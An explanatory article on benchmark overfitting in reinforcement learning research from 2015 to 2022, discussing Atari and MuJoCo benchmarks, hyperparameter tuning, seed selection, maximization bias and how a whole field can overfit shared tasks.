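# Benchmark overfitting in reinforcement learning research, 2015–2022

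## The claim, and how reinforcement learning methods are tested

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Researchers compare RL methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks that any laboratory can run. From 2015 to 2022, academic papers mostly used two benchmarks, a collection of Atari 2600 video games and a group of simulated robots in a physics engine called MuJoCo, and reported steady gains on both. Critics inside the field suspect that many of these gains came from fitting the methods to those games and robots, a problem called benchmark overfitting.

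Ashvin Nair made the claim in Latent Space's *[State of RL/Reasoning] IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer* (2025), a podcast interview recorded at the NeurIPS conference and published on 30 December 2025. Nair did a PhD at Berkeley under Sergey Levine from 2017 to 2022, worked at OpenAI, and then moved to Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Nair said that academics in those years thought they were making a ton of progress, but "we probably kind of overfit to the benchmarks pretty heavily." They had given themselves "a lot of, like, new knobs to tune" and implicitly tuned them until the benchmark scores rose. A knob is anything a researcher can adjust to change a score, such as a numerical setting, a detail of the code, the way the input is prepared, or the choice of tasks. Nair said that everyone knew at some level that this happened in single papers, but people found it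 harder to appreciate that it also happened at "a meta level for the whole community."

Nair also blamed academic taste, saying that universities give little credit for simple ideas that work and more for mathematical ones, which come with extra knobs. These quotations all come from a machine-made transcript that has "RO" for "RL" in one place and misspells Levine's name, so a few words may be wrong. The meaning is reliable enough, since Latent Space's own summary of the episode also mentions overfitting, implicit knobs and a preference for complex ideas.

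### Agents, returns and seeds

At each step, the environment (the game or simulated task) gives the agent an observation. The agent picks an action, and the environment returns a reward, a single number, and the next observation. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy. In *Rainbow*, Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017) write the agent's goal as a discounted sum of future rewards, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. A value function is a learned estimate of that sum for a given situation or action.

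Benchmark scores are usually undiscounted returns, meaning the total reward over one episode (one play of the game or one attempt at the task). *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) points out that most agents are trained to maximize discounted rewards, but papers rank them by undiscounted ones.

Before training starts, the researcher sets the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the agent's neural network. Another number, the seed, fixes the run's random choices. In RL, the seed often affects the result, though it shouldn't. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, describes ten runs that differed only in their seed on Pendulum, a tiny task in which the agent must balance a pendulum upright. Seven runs worked and three failed. Hyperparameters matter even more. *The Trouble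 With Reinforcement Learning*, a letter from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gives a rough impression from practice that bad settings might slow ordinary deep learning by a factor of 3 or 10, and RL by a factor of 100, if the training converges at all.

### Atari and MuJoCo

The Atari benchmark, or Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), connects an agent to an emulator of the old console. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave their agent the screen image, 4 to 18 joystick actions to choose from, depending on the game, and the change in game score as its reward. They started with seven games, and later papers settled on 57. To compare games with different scoring, researchers rescale each score so that random play counts as 0% and a human tester's average as 100%, and they often report the median across games. A standard training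 run lasts 200 million frames, which is more than 38 days of play at 60 frames a second.

Even this simple set-up involves many choices. Mnih and colleagues shrank the picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels, fed in the last four frames together, repeated each action over several frames, and counted every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1. In games where the player has several lives, the software also lets researchers end an episode at the first lost life instead of at "game over". Castro found that this setting can change results a great deal, and it is off by default in two popular code libraries and on by default in two others.

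In the MuJoCo tasks, the agent sets the forces that move a simulated robot. Its input is usually the position and velocity of each joint, and includes no images. In HalfCheetah, the robot has two legs, can only run forward or backward in a vertical plane, and is rewarded for its speed. In Reacher, a two-part arm must bring its tip to a target. Hopper has one leg, and Humanoid, the difficult task, has 21 separate controls. According to Irpan, these tasks take between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn. He also explains that both benchmarks caught on because simulated experience is easy to generate and everyone who runs a given game uses the same reward.

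### Three families of methods

Value-based methods learn how good each action is and then mostly take the best one. The prototype is DQN (Deep Q-Network), by Mnih and colleagues. Its network takes the screen as input and outputs one number, Q, for each joystick action. Training pushes the Q of the action taken toward r + γ max Q′, the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. DQN stores its last million steps and trains on random samples of them. The 2015 version outscored the human level on 29 of 49 games with a single set of hyperparameters, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Rainbow, from DeepMind, then combined DQN with six published extensions, including a correction for overestimated Q values, more frequent replay of the most instructive steps, and random noise in the network for exploration. Hessel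 and colleagues list twelve settings for the combined agent. They started from the values in the original papers and adjusted the most sensitive ones by hand, for instance trying three learning rates and three values for the number of steps to look ahead. They then used identical settings on all 57 games, which rules out fitting the settings to each game separately, but not to Atari as a whole.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The agent acts, estimates how much better each action turned out than expected (its advantage, A), and makes the better actions more likely. Large updates can ruin a policy, so TRPO (trust region policy optimization) puts a hard limit on how far each update may move it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) at OpenAI introduced PPO (proximal policy optimization) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO achieves a similar effect with less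 computation. It takes the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes any incentive to push that ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, where ε is a hyperparameter. Both methods need a lot of experience because each round of updates requires fresh data from the current policy.

Off-policy actor-critic methods aim to learn from less experience. Off-policy learning means learning from data that a different or older version of the agent gathered. DQN also does this, but it has to compare every possible action, which it can't do when a robot's joint can take any force in a continuous range. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the subject of *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015), handles this with two networks: an actor that proposes an action and a critic that estimates its value. DDPG learned from few samples, but Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues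 (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, call it "notoriously challenging to use" because small changes in hyperparameters could break it. In their method, SAC, the agent maximizes reward plus α times the entropy of its policy, where entropy measures how spread out its choices are. They ran five seeds per task and reported that only one hyperparameter, the scale of the reward, needed tuning. Its best value differed between environments, so they advised tuning it for each task.

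Levine, Nair's doctoral supervisor, co-wrote *Soft Actor-Critic*, so Nair's criticism applies to Levine's work too. Nair named off-policy learning and value functions as the exciting ideas that had not really panned out, and added that the reason was not exactly clear. Off-policy learning has well-known stability problems, which might explain some of the disappointment without any overfitting.

### Tuning and scoring in the same environment

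In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, the researcher trains the model on one part of the data and scores it on the rest, so memorizing answers doesn't help. RL research in this period mostly had no such division. Irpan repeats a joke that deep RL is the one area of machine learning where it is "socially acceptable to train on the test set." A researcher would train an agent on HalfCheetah, adjust the method until the agent ran faster, and publish the score on that same task.

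The PPO paper gives a clear example and reports it openly. Schulman and colleagues first compared versions of their method on seven MuJoCo tasks, with three seeds on each. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best result on a task scores 1, clipping averaged 0.76 with ε at 0.1, 0.82 at 0.2 and 0.70 at 0.3. They chose 0.2 and used it to compare PPO with rival methods, again on MuJoCo tasks. The rivals were tuned too, so this doesn't suggest the comparison was unfair. But the choice of setting could matter as much as the choice of method. An alternative version of PPO, which penalized large updates instead of clipping them, scored 0.74 at its best setting, which is higher than clipping at 0.3 but lower than clipping at 0.2.

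Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues explained in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), before DQN existed, why RL is so prone to evaluation overfitting. A designer working with a fixed set of labelled data doesn't fully know the source of the data, so the safest choice is a method that would do well on many possible sources. An RL designer has the simulator, and can generate unlimited data and try any number of learning rates and starting values. By the time of the final test, there may be nothing left to learn about the environment. Fresh seeds at test time don't help, because they only produce new episodes of a task the designer already knows thoroughly. The creators of the Atari benchmark set some games aside for tuning and others for testing, but researchers gradually stopped doing this.

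### Three things called overfitting

The word covers at least three situations, and evidence for one of them can easily pass for evidence of another.

An agent can memorize its training environment, learning a policy that works there but fails after a small change. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, agents that all reached the best possible reward in training performed very differently in tests. Irpan describes a simple two-player game from his own research, in which his team trained one player against a perfect opponent. The trained player did well against that opponent, but its performance dropped when it faced an imperfect one.

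A method, including its hyperparameters and code, can also overfit a benchmark. The test for this is to train a new agent from scratch in a different environment. Atari illustrates the difference between an overfit agent and an overfit method. A DQN network trained on one game could not play another well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, but the same architecture and training procedure worked on many games. The method was fairly general even though each agent was narrow. The literature's many demonstrations of brittle agents therefore do little by themselves to support Nair's claim.

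Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, called this second kind "method overfitting", a term from a 1998 article by Emanuel Falkenauer. In the 2011 paper they call it environment overfitting. An algorithm is overfit in this sense when its designer has customized it so closely to the evaluation environment that it performs poorly in other environments for which it was intended. Their extreme case is Mountain Car, a classic exercise in which an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley. The best policy is well known, so a "learning algorithm" could simply contain that policy and learn nothing. On this benchmark it would beat every algorithm that actually learns, but it would fail at nearly everything else.

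The words "for which it was intended" are important because Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, or specializing a method to the whole range of problems one cares about, from overfitting, or specializing it to the test at the expense of that range. If somebody only wants to play Atari games, tuning to Atari is fitting, and there is nothing wrong with it. The charge against RL research therefore assumes that Atari and MuJoCo were meant to represent a wider range of problems. That assumption seems safe, since the ALE's creators presented it as a platform for "general, domain-independent AI technology", and Castro remarks that most RL research does not aim to produce superhuman video-game players.

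To guard against overfitting, Whiteson and colleagues proposed scoring methods on many randomly drawn variants of a task, and they tested the idea on Mountain Car and two other classic tasks. They randomly varied the scale of the observations between variants, tuned each of three designs by trying 3,024 configurations on 25 variants, and then tested the best configuration of each on 100 new variants. A design that adapted to the scale as it learned clearly beat one with a fixed range and roughly matched one that was given the true range in advance. On a single familiar task, the adaptive design would have shown no benefit, because the designer could have looked up the range and set it by hand. Whiteson and colleagues admit that they built the experiment to favour adaptation, but it still shows that a single-environment benchmark can hide a useful property and reward prior knowledge instead.

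In the third situation, a whole field is fitted to a benchmark. Individual papers may do modest, defensible tuning while the community as a whole keeps the ideas that happen to suit Atari and drops the rest. Nair thought people underrated this part of his claim. This concern also predates the deep-learning boom. Whiteson and colleagues cite earlier critics who asked whether rising benchmark scores reflected better learning or "simply an increase in prior knowledge about those environments." They also stress that the bias is usually unintentional, which agrees with Nair's "implicitly".

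### What insiders said at the time

Irpan, who had worked on deep RL at Google Brain, raised these worries in his February 2018 essay, early in the period Nair describes. He wrote that anyone who wants to do well in one environment is "free to overfit like crazy" and will then probably do badly in any other. He complained that results depended on the random seed, and cited a finding by Peter Henderson and colleagues that different implementations of the same algorithm performed differently on the same task with the same hyperparameters. He described his view of the field with Andrew Ng's phrase about short-term pessimism balanced by even more long-term optimism.

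Irpan made a related complaint to Nair's, but he wrote mostly about narrow agents and unreliable training, and much less about whether the published improvements were real. Two years later Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems on Irpan's list, and pointed to more sample-efficient methods and to robust agents that cope with unfamiliar settings. That reply is hard to assess because its evidence is the published literature, whose reliability is in dispute. Castro, at Google DeepMind, was still warning in 2025 that research focused on performance "runs the risk of overfitting on academic benchmarks", though he described as a risk what Nair said had probably happened.

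### Turning the claim into questions

Nair's remark carries some weight because he saw the research firsthand and had little reason to disparage his own group's work. But he was speaking from memory, in a conversation three years after his PhD, and had since helped build large language models with a different style of RL. He gave no figures and named no overfit papers. His claim can still be divided into four questions that experiments and surveys can address.

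- **Did methods gain knobs?** Rainbow's twelve settings suggest so, but a method can have many settings and be sensitive to few of them.
- **Did the knobs produce the gains?** If a new method keeps its lead after researchers strip out its special settings and code details, the credit belongs to the main idea.
- **Did the gains survive fair re-runs?** Here the older method, the baseline, gets the same tuning effort and enough seeds. A lead that disappears was a lead in effort or luck.
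- **Did the gains carry over to new environments?** This is the most direct test of overfitting, and the result needs careful reading. A method may lose its lead elsewhere because its designers tuned it to the benchmark, or because the new tasks reward different abilities.

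## How tuning inflates a score inside one paper

A researcher who tries several settings and reports the best score will usually report a score that is too high. Every RL score depends partly on the random seeds, so the winning setting tends to be both good and lucky, and the luck raises its published score. Statisticians call this maximization bias, and it can occur without any dishonesty. The bias grows with the number of settings tried, so a new method with many hyperparameters tends to benefit more than an older one with few.

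### The best of k settings

Suppose a researcher tries k settings of one method, and all of them are equally good, with the same true mean return μ. Runs of a setting differ only in their seed, and they scatter around μ with standard deviation σ. The researcher averages n seeds per setting, which cuts the scatter to σ/√n. Each average is then μ plus σ/√n times a draw from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Since the researcher keeps the highest average, the expected reported score is

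μ + c_k · σ/√n

where c_k is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With a single setting there is nothing to choose, and c_k is 0. It is 0.56 for two settings, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty.

Suppose a new method and a baseline are equally good, with σ = 600 points and three seeds per setting, so that σ/√n is about 346. If the researcher tries five settings of the baseline and twenty of the new method, the baseline's best score will be about 403 points too high on average, and the new method's about 647. The new method will then appear to lead by about 244 points, only because the researcher tried fifteen more settings of it.

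A spread of 600 is realistic for MuJoCo. In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran their own version of SAC on Hopper and got a mean of 2,475 with a standard deviation of 614. A false lead of 244 would look like a 10% improvement there. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) measured spreads between 990 and 1,454 for two versions of DDPG on HalfCheetah.

The number of settings grows quickly with the number of knobs. Three values for each of m knobs make 3^m combinations. With σ still at 600, the formula gives these inflations:

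| Knobs (m) | Settings (3^m) | c_k | Inflation with 3 seeds | Inflation with 30 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.85 | 290 | 90 |
| 2 | 9 | 1.49 | 510 | 160 |
| 3 | 27 | 2.00 | 690 | 220 |
| 5 | 243 | 2.8 | 970 | 310 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 3.5 | 1,200 | 380 |

The inflation grows slowly, because c_k never exceeds √(2 ln k). Going from five knobs to seven multiplies the number of settings by nine but adds less than a quarter to the bias. Few researchers run such a grid. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu, 2023) gives the 2,187 runs for seven knobs as its example of a search too large to do by hand. Researchers usually adjust a few knobs at a time, which makes k smaller but hard to count, because k should include every variant that the designer tested on the benchmark and then dropped.

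For a fixed amount of computing, using more seeds and fewer settings reduces this bias. Sixty runs split across twenty settings with three seeds each give the inflation of 647 above, while six settings with ten seeds each give about 240.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the settings are equally good, that their scores have the same spread and a bell-shaped distribution, and that the runs are independent. It also assumes that the researcher publishes the same runs used to choose the setting.

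Equal merit is the least realistic of these assumptions. Eimer and colleagues varied the hyperparameters of PPO, DQN and SAC one at a time, and in only 7 of 126 cases did the worst value score within one standard deviation of the best. When settings differ that much, the one with the highest score is often the best one, and the bias shrinks. Equal merit is the worst case, so the figures above are upper bounds for that level of noise. But the bias doesn't vanish. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the general rule that the expected maximum of several noisy averages is at least as large as the maximum of their true means. Neighbouring values of a hyperparameter also often perform similarly. In most of the cases that Eimer and colleagues plotted, the score ranges of adjacent values overlapped.

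Some settings are better than others, so tuning also brings real improvements. In *CRAX* (2026), which presents a benchmark for safe RL, lowering PPO's clipping range ε from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three PPO-based methods on one task from 25–34 to about 81, enough to overtake a rival method called FOCOPS. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal in offline RL, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Across 49 datasets, an algorithm called BCQ beat one called IQL with the published settings, but IQL came out ahead after thorough tuning. A researcher who tunes a new method harder than its baseline can therefore create an unfair lead through both luckier seeds and better settings, and the formula accounts only for the seeds.

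### Scores with two humps

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve can fail badly. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran DQN 250 times with the same default settings on Cartpole, a simple task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. About 70% of the runs scored around 20, no better than random play, and about 30% scored around 250. The mean is therefore close to 90, though hardly any run scored near that.

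A small sample from such a distribution can mislead in either direction. If a failed run scores 20 and a successful one scores 250, three seeds will all fail about 34% of the time and all succeed about 3% of the time. A researcher who tries several settings with this distribution has a 13% chance of finding at least one that succeeds on all three seeds if they try five, and a 42% chance if they try twenty. The paper would then report about 250, nearly three times the true mean, with almost no variation between seeds.

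The best setting also depends on the summary statistic, which is one more thing the researcher can tune. Among four learning rates for DQN on Cartpole, Patterson and colleagues found that 2⁻¹⁰ gave the highest peak scores, 2⁻⁷ gave the fewest disastrous runs and 2⁻⁹ gave the highest average.

### Ten thousand simulated papers

The same study measured how often noise and tuning together lead to a wrong conclusion. Patterson and colleagues compared four algorithms on six small tasks. Two of them, DQN and a variant called DeepQ, used neural networks and differed only in how they penalize prediction errors. The other two, QLearning and ESARSA, used a much simpler technique, tile coding, which divides the range of possible observations into overlapping grids. The researchers tried 48 settings of each neural-network algorithm and 72 of each tile-coding algorithm, and ran every setting 250 times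 on every task. They used those runs to produce a ranking of the algorithms that they could treat as the true one.

They then simulated 10,000 papers by drawing a few runs per setting at random from this collection. For each simulated paper, they picked the best setting of each algorithm for each task and ranked the four algorithms. The table gives the share of simulated papers with an incorrect ranking.

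| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Even with 30 runs per setting, more than a fifth of the simulated Acrobot papers ranked the four algorithms incorrectly. The simulated researchers favoured no algorithm and tuned each one on a large grid, so the errors came from noise and not from neglected baselines. However, any mistake in the order counted as an error, so two nearly tied algorithms could produce a high error rate by themselves, even though swapping them would do little harm. The tasks are also far smaller than Atari or MuJoCo, where 250 runs of every setting would take too much compute for anyone to repeat the exercise.

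### One setting for every environment

Patterson and colleagues proposed the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark (CHS) to reduce the problem. The researcher runs every hyperparameter setting on every environment with a few seeds. Returns on different tasks have different scales, so the researcher replaces each return with the fraction of all recorded results on that task that are lower. The researcher then selects the one setting with the highest average across the environments and runs it many more times to get the score for publication.

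CHS ranked the four algorithms correctly overall in all 10,000 simulated experiments, using three seeds per setting to choose the settings and 250 for the final score. It took about 1,762 hours of processor time, while ordinary tuning with ten runs per setting took about 2,208 hours and still made the errors in the table. Averaging explains much of the difference, because each setting's average covers 18 runs, three on each of six tasks, and the researcher makes one choice per algorithm instead of six. The rankings on individual tasks were less reliable.

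CHS also revealed overfitting unrelated to lucky seeds. Patterson and colleagues used all 250 runs to find the best setting for each task, which nearly eliminates luck, and compared its performance with the single CHS setting's. Performance was substantially lower under CHS, by almost 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 in some simulated experiments. DeepQ looked reliable with a separate setting for each task, but with one setting for all six it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. Performance dropped more for the tile-coding algorithms than for the neural-network ones, which the researchers attribute to the tile-coding algorithms having more settings (72 versus 48).

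This approach works less well when the researcher tunes on only some of the environments. Choosing the setting on two randomly picked tasks with three seeds, and then testing on all six, gave the right order in only about 40% of experiments. The paper that introduced the Atari benchmark recommended a similar procedure, with five games for tuning. Atari games have more in common with each other than these six tasks do, though, so the result may not apply to them. The CHS paper also concedes that a laboratory with more computing power can still tune its favourite algorithm for longer.

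In a larger demonstration, Patterson and colleagues used CHS to test the random noise that DDPG adds to its actions in order to explore. The original version used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each random push resembles the one before. Later researchers switched to Gaussian noise, with independent pushes, and said it made no difference, but published no evidence. Patterson and colleagues tried 36 settings of each version on 28 simulated control tasks, with three seeds per task, and then ran the chosen setting 30 times on each task. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise did better on only 10 of the 28 tasks, with a large advantage on just one, and overall there was no meaningful difference. A well-known method had kept a more complex component, with extra parameters, that gave no measurable benefit.

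Lucky seeds probably inflated MuJoCo results more than Atari results. Rainbow used the same settings for all 57 Atari games, so luck on one game largely cancels out against luck on the others. SAC's reward scale was tuned separately for each robot, with only a few seeds behind each choice.

### Good on the tuning seeds, worse on fresh ones

Eimer and colleagues tested the effect directly by letting three automatic tuning programs choose settings for PPO on Acrobot, where an agent must swing up a two-part arm, and for SAC on Pendulum. Each program had a budget equal to ten full training runs. They then trained new agents with the chosen settings on seeds the programs had not used. In the table, lower scores are better.

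| Task and tuning program | Seeds used for tuning | Score on tuning seeds | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, DEHB | 1 | 70.6 | 341.3 |
| Acrobot, random search | 1 | 77.8 | 136.8 |
| Acrobot, random search | 3 | 88.2 | 98.8 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 1 | 77.8 | 840.7 |
| Pendulum, PB2 | 3 | 133.3 | 171.0 |

DEHB, which tests many settings in short runs and continues only the promising ones, found the settings that looked best on Acrobot, but they performed more than four times worse on new seeds. The drop was smaller for random search with three seeds, which lost only about ten points.

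According to the formula, more tuning seeds should help, and going from one seed to three often did. Beyond three, scores on fresh seeds generally got worse. The settings DEHB chose for Acrobot scored about 465 on fresh seeds whether it tuned on five seeds or ten. Eimer and colleagues suggest that averaging over many seeds makes the search harder, and with a budget of ten runs the programs could not explore much. The fresh-seed scores also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 183 for DEHB's score of 341, so the individual numbers are rough.

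Results on harder tasks were mixed. PB2, which changes the settings while a group of agents trains, did about five times worse on fresh seeds in one game, Bigfish. But DEHB, also tested on fresh seeds, matched or beat hand-tuned settings on average across three simulated robots and three games. It used at most 64 runs, while the hand-tuned method on the games had used 810. So tuning produced real improvements as well as lucky ones. Eimer and colleagues recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, and equal tuning budgets for the new method and the baseline. Otherwise a paper may compare the new method's score on lucky tuning seeds with the baseline's score on ordinary ones.

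A search can often find a good setting even while exaggerating how good it is. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) distinguish inflated scores from bad choices of setting in supervised learning, where the noise comes mainly from limited validation data. They define overtuning as abandoning a setting for another that looks better but is actually worse. Reanalysing several large collections of tuning experiments, they found no overtuning in about 60% of runs. In about 10%, the final choice was worse than the default or the first setting tried. RL scores are noisier, so those rates may not carry over.

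### How many seeds are enough?

Colas and colleagues ran the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah in two groups of five seeds and compared the groups as if they were different algorithms. One group appeared to perform better. Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain, gave a p-value of 0.031, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Peter Henderson and colleagues had earlier found a similar false difference by splitting ten runs of one algorithm into two groups.

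Small samples can also hide a real difference. Colas and colleagues next compared two versions of DDPG, one that adds noise to the agent's actions and one that adds it to the network's parameters. With five seeds each, the averages were 3,523 and 4,905, but the difference was not significant in the t-test. They calculated that a test with five seeds each would have a 51% chance of missing a true gap of that size, compared with 19% for ten seeds. When they ran ten seeds, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

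Statistical tests are less reliable with few seeds. The bootstrap, a popular alternative to the t-test, estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed scores. With five seeds, its false-positive rate was about 10% instead of the intended 5%. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 20 samples, and recommend at least 20 runs for a first estimate of the spread. *CRAX* measured the uncertainty on eight safe-RL tasks. On average, the 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than twenty, only because the first runs happened to agree.

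These calculations assume that the researcher fixed both settings before collecting the data. If the researcher tries twenty settings of a method that is no better than the baseline, and tests each independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is 64%. Colas and colleagues recommend correcting for this, for example by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. The correction requires an accurate count of everything the researcher tried, which researchers who tune by hand rarely have.

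### Choosing among seeds

A researcher can also select among seeds directly. If someone trains 30 agents with the same hyperparameters and publishes the average of the best five, and scores are normally distributed, that average lies about 1.45 standard deviations above the true mean, or 867 points for σ = 600. This is more than the inflation from trying twenty settings with three seeds each.

In their 2023 guide, Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce SAC's published results on HalfCheetah. Their average over 30 seeds was too low until they added a random exploration phase that was in the code but not in the paper. The average then matched closely, but the runs still varied more than in the original, which used five seeds. Picking the best five of the 30 brought the curves closer to the published ones. Patterson and colleagues point out that five runs can easily vary less than thirty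 by chance, so this doesn't show that SAC's designers selected seeds.

Choosing a single trained agent adds another source of noise. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, then had each trained agent play its game 100 times. The same agent's score could vary widely from one play to the next. On Breakout, agents trained with PPO covered nearly the whole range of scores possible in the first level. On Q*bert, agents trained with A2C averaged 2,425, one of the scores they achieved least often.

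Clary and colleagues warn that picking the agent with the highest single score favours erratic agents over good ones, because an agent whose scores vary widely is more likely to produce an extreme one. The same applies to choosing hyperparameters when one setting gives noisier runs than another. The simplest correction they suggest is to have the winning agent play again and report the new scores. This takes little compute because the agent needs no further training, but it corrects only for luck in the games played. Detecting a lucky training run requires new training runs.

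### What new seeds should remove

In the example with σ = 600, suppose the researcher retrains each method with its winning setting on new seeds. The new runs played no part in choosing the settings, so their expected inflation is zero. On average, the baseline's score drops by about 403 points and the new method's by about 647, which removes the lead of 244 but keeps any advantage from a better idea or setting.

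Results that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 show how to apply this prediction. They had a language model rewrite the code of RL algorithms, narrowed the candidates to five finalists per task, trained each finalist with three seeds and reported the one with the highest average. If the five finalists were equally good, this last step alone would inflate the score by 1.16·σ/√3, where σ is the spread between seeds. On Hopper, the winner's spread of 862 gives an inflation of about 580 points, more than the reported improvement of 306 over standard SAC. On HalfCheetah, the spread of 1,554 gives about 1,040 points, but the improvement was 3,960. The Hopper gain could therefore vanish with new seeds, while most of the HalfCheetah gain should survive. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, the reported improvement was 141-fold, but the three seeds scored 2.9, 2,887.3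 and 3.9, so the entire gain depends on one run.

The usual safeguard is to choose hyperparameters using one set of seeds and report results from another, which gives an unbiased score for the chosen setting. Patterson and colleagues call this a reasonable starting point in their 2023 guide, but note that the first stage may select an inferior setting, and many runs in the second stage will then only measure that setting's performance precisely. They suggest repeating the whole selection on resampled data to see how much the result changes, and trying the same number of settings for each method. For instance, if one method has a single hyperparameter with six values, a method with two hyperparameters should get three values of one and two of the other.

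Rerunning a method with new seeds can't show that a setting is overfitted to one environment, because the setting's advantage disappears only when someone trains the method in a different environment.

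## How a whole field can overfit when each paper is sound

A research field can overfit a benchmark even if every paper in it is reasonably careful. Reviewers judge papers one at a time, but the field as a whole picks among hundreds of ideas by their scores on the same few tasks. That is also a form of tuning, and no single paper reports it. It works roughly like this:

1. Many groups try ideas on the same Atari games or MuJoCo robots. Most of the ideas don't help, and the groups drop them without publishing.
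2. A few ideas beat the record. Some are better in general, some happen to suit those tasks, and some had lucky seeds. These become papers.
3. Other researchers start from the winners' code, default settings and choice of tasks.
4. They look for further improvements on the same tasks, and the cycle repeats.

A field can overfit to its benchmarks without anyone cheating. In the Latent Space interview, Nair said that the AI research community isn't cheating but makes many "implicit decisions" to pursue the benchmarks that matter most, and that the same thing happened in RL.

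### Twenty groups and one useless idea

Suppose a researcher counts an idea as a success if its measured lead over the baseline is more than two standard errors. If the scores follow a bell curve, a useless idea passes this test 2.3% of the time. If someone tries 20 independent variants of the useless idea, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%.

The 37% chance is the same whether one group tries all 20 variants or twenty groups try one each. A single group knows how many variants it tried and can demand a larger lead to compensate. Twenty separate groups each run one honest test at the normal standard. Nineteen or so move on to something else, and the lucky one publishes. Reviewers can't find an error in its paper, because the problem lies in the experiments that nobody wrote up. A useless idea that passes will show a lead of about 2.4 standard errors on average,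 which looks convincing.

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) say that comparing single scores without a significance test is like buying lottery tickets. They write that a false record is then "only a matter of time", even when the two models are equally good.

False records can also build on one another. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out an example for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, and the same arithmetic applies to a public leaderboard. Suppose a field starts with one method and its score, then tests 99 new proposals, none of them any better, and accepts a proposal whenever its score beats the current record. With independent errors, the i-th score has a 1/i chance of being the highest of the first i, so the expected number of new records is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2. The last record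 will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the first score on average, but the expected improvement on an independent test is zero.

With three seeds per method and the spread of 600 points used earlier for MuJoCo, 2.5 standard deviations of the mean score come to about 870 points. A reader of that literature would see four successive improvements and a substantial total gain. Chen and colleagues present this as a reference point, not an estimate for real systems. Real proposals resemble each other, so their errors are correlated and fewer of them set records. Requiring a clear margin for a new record also changes the count.

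If the next group retrains the best-scoring method with new random seeds before trying to beat it, this removes the luck of the original seeds from the comparison, but any advantage from fitting the benchmark's tasks remains.

### Reusing the same test

Statisticians have studied a closely related problem in supervised learning, the repeated use of one test set (or holdout set). The test is fair only if the model doesn't depend on the test set. When researchers use a test score to decide what to try next, a practice called adaptive reuse, the test set starts to act as training data.

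Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how much reusing a holdout set can inflate accuracy, even when the data contain no pattern. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip. A simulated analyst found variables that correlated with the label in the training data, kept only those with a similar correlation in the holdout data, and let the 500 strongest vote on the label. This classifier scored over 63% on both sets, though no classifier can beat 50% on fresh data.

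The analyst double-checked every variable, but each check let a little of the holdout set's noise into the classifier, and 500 small errors in the same direction added up to 13 percentage points. Researchers do something similar when they assemble an RL method from parts that each raised the score on the same benchmark. Rainbow, which combines six published extensions of DQN, has this structure. Its gains were not necessarily accidental, because its parts may well be useful, whereas the 500 variables were worthless by design.

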